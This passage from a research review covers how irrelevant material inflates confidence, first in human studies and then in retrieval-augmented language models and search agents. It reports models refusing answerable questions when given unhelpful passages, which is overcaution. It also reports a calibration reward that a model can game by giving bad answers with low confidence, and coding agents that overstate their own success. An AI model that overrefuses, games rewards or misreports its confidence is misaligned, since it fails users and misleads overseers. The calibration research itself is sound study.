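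Both groups rated the expertise needed to land a plane at about 4.4 out of 5 in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second, so the video did not mislead people about the difficulty of the task. They seem to have known that landing a plane takes great skill but failed to apply this to themselves until the comparison with a pilot reminded them.

It is less clear that fluency was responsible. If the video worked by making a landing easier to imagine, viewers should have said it was easier to imagine than people who hadn't watched it did, but they didn't in either experiment. Viewers who found a landing easy to imagine were also more confident, and this link was weaker in the comparison group, which fits the fluency account but doesn't establish it. Because the comparison group watched no video, the experiments can't separate the effect of seeing a landing from the effect of watching any video.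 Unlike the photographs in the 2015 experiments, the video also affected people who had seen only one condition, which suggests that something other than fluency may have been responsible.

An experienced pilot put the chance of surviving such a landing at 10–15%, far below the average ratings. This is only a loose comparison, because the ratings were not probabilities (38 need not mean a 38% chance) and many people in both groups gave very low ratings. The difference between the two groups is better evidence of overconfidence, because a useless video should not have changed the ratings, whatever the scale.

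Watching the same thing repeatedly may strengthen the illusion. Jordan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who watched an expert hit the bullseye with a dart 20 times expected to score about 10 points more with their own throw than people who watched once. Having to explain a complicated process step by step has the opposite effect, making people less sure that they understand it. Jordan and colleagues suggest that a video that went through each action might have made viewers judge themselves more accurately.

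### Neuroscience in bad explanations

The experiments described so far added material to bare claims, whereas in 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues added neuroscience to explanations. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes the design. Participants read about a psychological finding and then an explanation for it, and rated how satisfying they found the explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding. Each kind came with or without neuroscience that contributed nothing to the reasoning.

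A circular explanation of why people forget names might say that names are hard to remember. Adding that brain scans show activity in memory regions when people try to recall a name makes this sound more scientific, but it only restates the original observation in terms of the brain. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* gives this as the main reason the neuroscience in Weisberg's experiments was irrelevant.

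The first experiment tested 81 novices. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people without expertise rated explanations higher when they contained neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. Experts thought the added neuroscience made good explanations worse. Novices could still tell good explanations from bad ones, but the neuroscience made the difference less clear to them.

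The added sentences also made the explanations longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found in 2015 that length and neuroscience each had a separate effect. They also had people choose between a good explanation and a bad one. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that people usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This is stronger evidence of harm than a rise in ratings, because the irrelevant detail changed which explanation people preferred.

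Any mention of the brain had the same effect, even without technical vocabulary. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016), by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, found that people preferred explanations in several sciences when they referred to smaller parts or more fundamental processes, even if these were irrelevant to the explanation's logic. People also favour explanations that list more causes, or that merely give the phenomenon a name. An AI system's explanation might therefore be more appealing if it mentioned dopamine when explaining a fall in sales, or electrons when explaining a chemical reaction.

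Like preference votes, though, satisfaction ratings cannot settle whether the neuroscience also made people surer that the explanation was true.

### Brain images

The related and widely cited claim that pictures of brains are persuasive has much weaker support. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that students rated the scientific reasoning in a neuroscience article more highly when it included a brain image, but not when it included a bar graph. After failing to build on this result, Michael and colleagues published ten replications in 2013 with nearly 2,000 participants. Even with the original data included, they found that a brain image had little or no influence. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* contrasts this finding with the earlier claim. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists further studies and reviews that failed to find the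 effect, and reports conflicting results from studies of brain images shown to jurors.

The type of judgment could explain why a picture of a nut can sway people when a picture of a brain can't. In the photograph experiments, people made dozens of quick guesses about claims they knew nothing about, some with pictures and some without. Someone who reads a whole article can judge its reasoning directly, and has no second version to compare it with.

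Readers' existing beliefs may matter more than the picture. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their views, and criticised the same study when it did not. This resembles the earlier experiment on the school merger, where confidence depended on which side the arguments supported. Scurich and Shniderman also wrote that attempts to replicate the effects of both neuroscience text and brain images had largely failed. The 2015 and 2016 experiments have since strengthened the evidence for an effect of text, but not of images.

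### Interesting digressions in lessons

Education researchers have studied irrelevant additions, which they call seductive details, for longer. In *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025) define them as interesting digressions in learning materials. Writers include them to make a lesson more appealing, and they can be true and well told. For example, a lesson on how lightning forms might include a story about a golfer who was struck by it.

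In one early study described in *Inconsistent seduction*, 93% of people who read a plain passage reported all its main ideas, compared with 43% of those whose passage also contained seductive details. The second group tended to list some of these details as important.

Harp and Mayer looked for the cause in four experiments published in 1998. Students who read a science passage with seductive details recalled fewer main ideas and solved fewer problems that required them to apply what they had read. Highlighting the main ideas, stating the learning objectives and signposting the structure did not reliably help. Seductive details hurt performance more at the beginning of the passage than at the end. Harp and Mayer concluded that readers organise a passage around whatever theme the details suggest, so a reader who starts with the golfer reads the physics as part of a story about accidents. An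 early impression influenced Oskamp's judges in a similar way.

In *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023) tested how irrelevant details affected 247 online learners. They distinguished disruption, in which readers try and fail to connect the details with the lesson, from diversion, in which readers think hard about the details instead of the lesson. They concluded that the details can hamper learning without causing disruption.

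Later reviews support the effect but suggest it is more modest than it looked in the early studies. Rey's 2012 meta-analysis of 39 studies found a small to medium loss in what people remembered and a medium loss in how well they applied it. *Inconsistent seduction* points to confounds and inconsistent results in this research. One difficulty is that a passage with extra details is also longer, so some of the loss may come from length rather than irrelevance.

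Most of these studies measured learning but not confidence. They show that irrelevant material can lower accuracy, which would create overconfidence even if confidence stayed the same. Wiley's 2019 study of a geoscience text is an exception that also examined students' beliefs about their learning. According to Jordan and colleagues, students who read a paragraph on climate change reported understanding the science better when the paragraph came with a photograph of a flooded street. If such pictures also distract readers from the science, students could learn less from an illustrated text while believing they had learned more.

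### Belief, satisfaction and confidence

Few of the experiments on irrelevant material measured confidence in an answer that researchers could mark right or wrong. The effects with the strongest evidence are not always the ones most closely related to confidence.

| Addition | What researchers measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Belief, sometimes confidence | Strong, from 182 studies |
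| Related photographs | Belief | Strong for mixed sets, but no effect when people see one condition |
| Easily read colours | Belief | Weak, with recent failures to replicate |
| Photographs of a process | Felt understanding | Moderate, from six experiments |
| Plane-landing video | Confidence in one's own ability | Limited, and dependent on question order |
| Irrelevant neuroscience text | Satisfaction | Moderate, with some failures to replicate |
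| Brain images | Rated quality of reasoning | Little or no effect in large replications |
| Seductive details | Learning | Fairly strong on average, but inconsistent |

Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, came closest to measuring confidence against truth. They analysed 29,490 judgments by 247 people in three datasets. Participants first sorted statements, such as "Bob Dylan works part-time as a winemaker", by topic. Ten minutes later, they judged a mixture of old and new statements true or false and rated their certainty from 1 to 6. They did the same a week later with other statements.

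Repetition raised confidence in all three sets of data, by about 0.6 points in the newest. Confidence rose even when people judged the repeated statement false, though it rose more when they judged it true. The effect was weaker after a week. Whether the statement was actually true made no consistent difference. In one set, people were surer when they correctly called a true statement true, but Stump and colleagues did not find this in the other two. Confidence was rated from 1 to 6, so the results cannot give an overconfidence gap in percentage points, but confidence that rises about equally for true and false statements does not help people tell them apart.

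## Language models given extra passages to read

Many AI systems answer questions using passages that a search system has found. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers use it because a model's own knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date, and a good passage can supply the missing fact. But search systems also return passages that are wrong, irrelevant or only loosely related to the question. A well-calibrated model would become more confident when a passage supported its answer and less confident when passages conflicted, and its confidence would not change when a passage was irrelevant.

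### Three passages from Wikipedia

*NOVA*, a paper by Liu and colleagues that first appeared as *NAACL*, tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two DeepSeek models built on the Llama and Qwen families. All four are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each question, the models read three retrieved passages, reasoned step by step, answered and stated their confidence as a percentage. The test used 800 questions from each of three public datasets and 150 from a fourth, Bamboogle.

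Averaged over the four datasets, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method, which means stated confidence typically differed from accuracy by 41 to 58 percentage points. AUC averaged between 0.55 and 0.68, so confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

ECE depended heavily on the kind of question. It was 0.17–0.27 on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions, but 0.57–0.76 on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, which limits how far its stated confidence can exceed its accuracy. Grading may have added to the errors, because a right answer was marked wrong if it didn't contain one of the accepted answers.

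These averages do not show that the passages caused the overconfidence, because small models can be badly overconfident without any passages.

### Adding passages that do not help

To test the passages' effect, Liu and colleagues controlled which ones two of the models received. In the baseline condition, the model received one passage containing the correct answer. In the other conditions, it received the same passage plus two that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be irrelevant, related to the question but unhelpful, or contradictory. The contradictory passages gave plausible support for a wrong answer. Each pair of figures below shows the change from the baseline for Llama-3.1-8B, then for the DeepSeek model based on Llama.

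| Two added passages | Stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Rose | Rose moderately | Fell by 8.6% and 15.7% |
| Related but unhelpful | Rose | Rose | Fell by 4.6% and 10.7% |
| Contradictory | Stayed about level | Rose by 31.6% and 35.1% | Fell by 9.1% and 16.1% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, a percentage change in ECE sometimes means a proportion and sometimes a number of points, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.)

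Like the photographs of macadamia nuts, the irrelevant passages gave no evidence about the answer, so the whole rise in confidence was unwarranted. Liu and colleagues think the amount of information made the models overconfident. Alternatively, the helpful passage may have looked more convincing beside two that were obviously useless.

Contradictory passages hardly changed the model's confidence, so most of the rise in ECE must have come from a fall in accuracy. Choosing the wrong answer may sometimes have been reasonable, because two passages opposed the correct answer and the model might have had no other way to decide. But its confidence should have fallen when the passages disagreed. People did better in the school merger experiment, where reading the opposing arguments lowered their confidence.

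### Training models to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should treat its passages:

- If passages contradict each other, the model should set them aside and give the answer and confidence it would have given without them.
- If a passage is irrelevant, the model should respond as if it were absent.
- If no passage is helpful, the model should rely on its own knowledge.

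The rule about irrelevant passages follows from Bayes' theorem, but the other two rules are less exact. When passages conflict, one may come from a much better source, and a model that ignores them all loses that information. And if a search would usually find support for a true answer, finding none should lower confidence.

To teach the rules, Liu and colleagues had each model write 16 responses to each of 6,000 training questions. In each response, the model first judged whether the passages were useful, then answered and stated its confidence. The researchers discarded responses in which the model misjudged the passages or did not apply the rules. For each question, they then kept the response whose confidence best matched the outcome, meaning high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. This left 1,945 examples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small,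 specialised set of data.

Averaging the published scores of the four models gives:

| Method | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Prompt that states the rules | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning with passage judgments and rules | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Stating the rules in the prompt reduced ECE about half as much as the full method did but did not improve AUC. The models' confidence came closer to their accuracy on average, but it was no better at distinguishing correct answers from errors. Fine-tuning on answers and confidence alone barely helped, so the models seem to have benefited from practice in judging the passages. The full method also worked with five passages instead of three and with passages from a real search system, and it maintained or improved accuracy in three of the four models.

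Even so, an ECE of 0.30 means stated confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points. The improvement also required access to the model's parameters, which users of commercial systems don't have.

### Reading confidence from probabilities

Medical questions gave less consistent results. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested nine models on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its preferred option, without letting it reason first, rather than asking it to state its confidence. Some prompts included a document explaining the correct answer, some included that document and two irrelevant ones, and others included only three irrelevant documents.

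The table shows the average confidence of six models in their wrong answers to 2,206 four-option questions, with the documents placed before the question.

| Model | No document | Supporting | Supporting and two irrelevant | Three irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 51% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| Meditron 70B | 40% | 43% | 47% | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | 41% | 40% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
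| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 53% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely raised confidence, which suggests that models can tell whether a document bears on the answer. Phi-3.5 is a clear exception, since irrelevant documents raised its confidence in wrong answers by 29 points and in right answers from 62% to 90%. The paper rates its behaviour as ideal by one measure because supporting documents raised its confidence further, but irrelevant documents should not have raised it at all.

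Steady confidence also doesn't prove that a model recognised the documents as irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence was 27–28% in every condition, even when it was given an explanation of the correct answer and chose correctly. With four options, confidence in the preferred one cannot fall below 25%, so this measure showed almost no difference between conditions for that model. PMC-LLaMA became less confident with every kind of document, including those that supported the correct answer.

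Some of these changes may come from the form of the prompt rather than the content of the documents, an effect Kim and Kang demonstrated.

The method used to estimate confidence can even reverse a result. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such methods. In one, a Llama model stated its confidence along with its answer. Another sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed. On a set of English questions, adding ten unhelpful passages improved the Brier score (lower is better) for stated confidence from 0.445 to 0.139, but worsened the score for agreement from 0.127 to 0.192.

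Unhelpful passages therefore appeared to improve or damage calibration depending on which of these measures was used. The scores also leave out refusals, so the passages may have changed which questions were scored as well as the confidence in each answer.

### Answering or refusing

A system that gives no confidence figure can still show doubt by declining to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether models declined when their passages lacked the necessary information. It calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can check sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because it could mean Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to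 Marseille makes it sufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the passages as sufficient or insufficient, and matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. Models refused fewer questions once they had passages:

| Model | Refusals without passages | Refusals with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop was appropriate, because many passages contained the answer and overall performance improved. But when the passages were insufficient, all the models often gave wrong answers instead of refusing. Joren and colleagues suggest that any passage may make a model more confident. The refusal rates alone cannot establish this, since a model might treat the presence of passages as a cue to answer without being more confident.

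Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would be too cautious, because the models tested still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly by using what they already knew, piecing together partial information or guessing between a few options. Joren and colleagues therefore decided which answers to withhold by combining the model's own confidence with the sufficiency label. The share of remaining answers that were correct rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though the label added nothing for Gemma on one dataset. The improvement implies that the models' confidence did not fully reflect whether the passages were sufficient.

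Zhou and colleagues found an apparently opposite problem, in which unhelpful passages led a model to refuse questions it could have answered. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| | No passages | Ten unhelpful | One supporting and nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions refused | 2.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Questions it could answer unaided but refused | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the answers it gave | 41% | 17% | 86% |
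| Brier score, including refusals | 0.245 | 0.325 | 0.079 |

Zhou and colleagues call the unhelpful passages irrelevant, but they chose passages similar to the question in wording and meaning to make the test difficult. These passages were therefore closer to Liu and colleagues' related but unhelpful passages than to their irrelevant ones. Such a passage may suggest a wrong answer, or that the question is harder than it looks.

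When given only unhelpful passages, the models refused too many questions and became strongly overconfident in the answers they still gave. Training a model to say "I don't know" had mixed effects. With ten unhelpful passages, Qwen refused 35.5% of answerable questions before this training. One common method raised that share to 67.8%, while another, which included unhelpful passages in the training examples, lowered it to 27.0%.

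Differences in the models and passages help reconcile the two studies' results. Joren and colleagues used models that often refused to answer without passages, and compared giving them no passages with giving them a mixture of sufficient and insufficient ones. Zhou and colleagues gave only unhelpful passages to a model that almost never refused without them. Passages could therefore lower the refusal rate in the first study and raise it in the second.

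Larger models have both problems too. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests models on flawed passages. On one dataset, the best model correctly refused 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. On a harder dataset with several documents per question, a different model did best, with 47.4%. GPT-4o rarely missed a necessary refusal on the easier dataset, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a model that fails to refuse may have noticed that the question lacks necessary information, but kept reasoning and given a definite answer anyway.

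### When search finds the answer

Good passages can improve both accuracy and calibration. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a single supporting passage alongside nine unhelpful ones raised Qwen's accuracy to 86% and sharply improved its Brier score. The models then became slightly underconfident on most questions.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports an even larger benefit from search. The study used 300 sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels and asked models to restore them.

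Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. Search also reduced its tendency to rate findings as more certain than the experts had. With the four labels numbered from 0 to 3, its average overstatement fell from 0.066 to 0.030. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%, and its overstatement fell from 0.265 to 0.097.

This result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding, because the two experiments measured different things. The climate experiment tested whether the model could identify how confident experts were in a finding. It did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers. A model could choose the right label every time and still be badly calibrated about its own accuracy.

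The test was also unusually favourable to search. The IPCC reports are public and print the label in brackets at the end of each sentence, so a search that found the original sentence would also find the answer. Lacombe and colleagues discuss whether models had seen the reports in training, but they do not list the availability of answers through search as a limitation. The result shows how much search can help when the exact answer is online, but it is a weaker guide to questions whose evidence is incomplete or disputed.

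Extra reasoning, which added text but no new facts, had a much worse effect. As Lacombe and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from zero to 384 tokens, its overstatement of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. Its accuracy first rose slightly to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and partly recovered at much higher limits.

### Larger and newer models

The models in the *NOVA* experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and Liu and colleagues did not test any larger ones. Frontier models can be much better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, in contrast to Lacombe and colleagues' result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though newer models were not always better. But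 a model that is well calibrated on such questions may still handle extra passages badly.

Irrelevant text still affects some recent models. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before maths and science problems. All five models in their main experiments reasoned less as a result. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote about two-thirds fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote about 16% fewer, and its accuracy did not change.

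Much of the lost reasoning would have come after the model had found a possible answer, when it might have checked its work. Rodionov and colleagues showed this by deleting the last 64 tokens of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and letting it continue. The model finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often when the irrelevant text was present. This suggests one way irrelevant passages could cause overconfidence, since a model that checks its answer less has fewer chances to find a reason to doubt it.

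*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) is the closest test of frontier models. Six models from different companies answered 41 invented finance and insurance questions, three times each. They were given a folder containing either only the documents needed for the answer or those documents plus many unnecessary ones. All six were less accurate when the folder included the unnecessary documents, by between 4 and 18 percentage points.

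Sánchez gives detailed confidence figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which was nearly always very confident, and Anthropic's Fable 5, whose confidence varied more. Combining those figures gives the following averages:

| Model and folder | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, needed documents only | 82.9% | 98.5% | 16 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 78.9% | 97.7% | 19 points |
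| Fable 5, needed documents only | 89.4% | 91.8% | 2 points |
| Fable 5, full folder | 80.5% | 88.2% | 8 points |

(The last row leaves out four answers that came without a confidence figure.)

These two models became less confident, unlike the small models given irrelevant passages, which became more confident. But their accuracy fell more than their confidence did, so both became more overconfident. Their gaps between confidence and accuracy, especially Fable 5's, were still far smaller than the calibration errors in *NOVA*.

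The comparison is loose, because these models chose which documents to open and may never have read many of the unnecessary ones. They also had a limited search budget. Fable 5 used it up on 55% of its attempts with the full folder and then had to answer with whatever it had found. Some of its errors may therefore have come from not finishing the search rather than from misreading the evidence.

Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When given the full folder, the six models had reported confidence of 80% or more in 72% of the answers originally graded as wrong. Under a provisional regrading, that share fell to about 50%.

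## AI agents that search the web

A search agent chooses what it reads, whereas researchers made that choice for the models in the experiments on retrieved passages. The agent writes a query, reads the results, decides what to look up next and answers when it has enough material. It can keep looking when the evidence is weak, but it can also settle on a plausible answer early and then search for support.

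### Search and code in the same model

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan and colleagues tested whether the effect on confidence depends on the kind of tool an agent uses. Evidence tools, such as web search, bring in outside information that may be wrong or irrelevant. Verification tools, such as a code interpreter, run programs the model has written and can expose its mistakes.

Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards. It answered questions unaided, then with a prompt that let it use a tool. They also tested a version with extra training in using the tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The search questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. The model searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web.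 The maths questions came from AIME, a hard American school competition, and the easier MATH-500.

Each cell below gives accuracy, then confidence on errors.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5%, 87.9% | 34.3%, 90.1% | 43.1%, 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7%, 85.9% | 22.4%, 91.1% | 27.4%, 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2%, 96.8% | 4.4%, 91.5% | 18.2%, 86.8% |
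| AIME 2025, code | 15.7%, 96.8% | 5.8%, 90.4% | 19.8%, 87.9% |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4%, 97.1% | 48.6%, 91.3% | 77.0%, 89.0% |

Confidence on errors here covers only the questions the model got wrong in all three settings. Search raised the model's confidence in these wrong answers, and the code interpreter lowered it.

On Natural Questions, prompting the model to search raised its confidence in its wrong answers by only 2 points, and training added another 5, so some of the increase may come from training rather than search. Training the model the same way without a tool would have separated the two effects. But training doesn't always raise confidence, since in maths it lowered the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

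### Whether the overall gap grew

The comparison doesn't include mean confidence across all questions, but the paper's other results can be used to estimate the change in the overconfidence gap.

On Natural Questions, if the unaided model's mean confidence was close to the 87.9% it gave its errors, the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy was about 72 points. The trained model was right 43.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.528. The gap can't be larger than ECE, so the trained model's gap was at most 52.8 points. Search and training together therefore probably narrowed the gap by about 20 points, even though they made the model more confident in its remaining errors. This inference would be wrong if the unaided model's mean confidence was below about 68%.

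Search helped less on HotpotQA, and the same calculation gives a less favourable result there. The unaided model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 67 points, and the trained model's ECE of 0.699 means its gap could be as large as 70. The trained model was so confident that nearly all of its calibration error was probably overconfidence, so confidence may have risen as much as accuracy, or slightly more.

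When Xuan and colleagues prompted the model to use code on MATH-500, its confidence on errors fell by 6 points, but its accuracy fell by 15, so the overall gap between its confidence and accuracy probably widened. Training reversed the loss of accuracy. The trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH-500 was 0.151, or about 15 points, well below the unaided model's likely gap of about 34 points.

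Training a larger model to search gave a result similar to the one on Natural Questions. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on eight sets of questions. Training raised its average accuracy from 13.7% to 37.0% and lowered its ECE from 0.633 to 0.518. The model could search both before and after training, so these gains show the benefit of searching well rather than of having a search tool. The trained model's confidence was still almost useless for finding errors (AUC 0.55).

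### Why search might make errors more confident

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error message. A search nearly always returns something, even when the results are irrelevant or insufficient, so the model gets little sign that its answer is wrong. It may become more confident just because it searched, or because a page repeats words from the question without supporting the answer.

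This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The model used search for factual questions and code for maths, so the subject may have mattered as well as the tool. Starting confidence also differed between the two. On maths errors it was already about 97% without a tool, which left almost no room for it to rise.

A better test would vary the feedback and keep the questions the same. If the explanation is right, hiding error messages from an agent that uses code should make it more confident in its wrong answers. Having a search tool return "no relevant results" when its best match is poor should make an agent less confident. To test whether searching itself raises confidence, researchers could give one agent the pages that another had found. If the agent that searched was more confident, the text alone could not explain the difference.

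Research on coding agents suggests that reading code without testing it does not prevent overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model had fixed a software problem. The models could read the finished code but not run tests. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average when the true success rate was 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%.

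Reviewers tended to judge success better before they saw the proposed fix. Their AUC fell from 0.62 before to 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Opus 4.5, though these differences were not statistically significant. In one case, a reviewer put the chance of success at 45% because the agent would need to know an obscure setting. Another reviewer saw a plausible-looking fix and gave 82%, but the fix failed. A finished program that a reviewer cannot run is another piece of evidence, much like a web page that seems to fit the question.

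Telling reviewers to look for bugs improved calibration, lowering expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for working and failing code, so it became more cautious without getting better at spotting failures.

Writing down its answer may also make a model more confident. Xu and colleagues asked for confidence after the last search and again after the answer, with no new evidence in between. Before any calibration training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.557 after the last search to 0.633 after the answer. Because the model was right only 13.7% of the time, this increase probably came mostly from higher confidence.

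### Rewarding good calibration

Ordinary search training rewards correct answers and ignores stated confidence. Xuan and colleagues designed a reward that depends on both:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right}\\[4pt] -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here *q* is stated confidence from 0 to 1, and β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers that set how much confidence matters. If both are 1, a right answer earns 1.99 at 90% confidence and 1.19 at 10%. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the confidence with the highest expected reward is

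$$q^*=\frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p+\beta_2(1-p)}$$

When β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is simply *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability.

Right answers always earn at least 1 and wrong answers never earn more than 0. An earlier reward, called RLCR, lacks this separation. It gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between confidence and the outcome, so a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, the same as a right answer with no confidence. A model can therefore avoid penalties by giving bad answers and disowning them. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions suggest that this happened:

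| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| New reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR produced excellent calibration but halved the number of correct answers. The new reward maintained accuracy and cut calibration error by about two-fifths. It also lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.610 to 0.192 on questions from a source the model had not trained on. Agents using a live web search service were still better calibrated with this reward than with ordinary training. On maths problems, the reward lowered ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024.

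Xu and colleagues tried the new reward on the 7-billion-parameter model and got more mixed results. Average ECE fell from 0.518 to 0.300, but accuracy also fell, from 37.0% to 33.5%, and calibration worsened on two of the eight question sets, including TriviaQA. Accuracy there was 63.5% and ECE was 0.424. Overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.365 at that accuracy, so the reward must have made the model underconfident on some answers. RLCR did not collapse in this test: its accuracy was 36.7% and its ECE was 0.188. The weakness Xuan and colleagues found therefore does not appear in every model.

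*DualStake*'s own method rewards calibration both after the last search and after the answer. It lowered ECE to 0.178 and raised AUC to 0.71, with an accuracy of 37.5%. Both studies tested only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so neither shows how well these rewards work on frontier models.

### Hard questions on the open web

BrowseComp, a test OpenAI released in April 2025, made overconfidence in search agents widely known. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Models that could browse had higher calibration error than models that could not, and the same pattern soon appeared on a Chinese counterpart.

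The evidence from the Chinese test, *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), is thin. Its one example is DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it. But the model's accuracy also fell, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, mean confidence was about 82% without search and 73% with it. On this estimate, search made the model less confident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew because accuracy fell more. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches repeatedly, had the highest accuracy in the test (42.9%) and by far the lowest calibration error (9%).

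Accuracy on BrowseComp has since risen sharply. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BrowseComp*, cite scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They built a harder test from Korean sources, in which agents must, for example, identify a song that meets several conditions. Each agent could search up to ten times for each of the 300 main questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
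|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6% |

The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. No model took the test without search, so these figures can't show whether search caused the errors in confidence.

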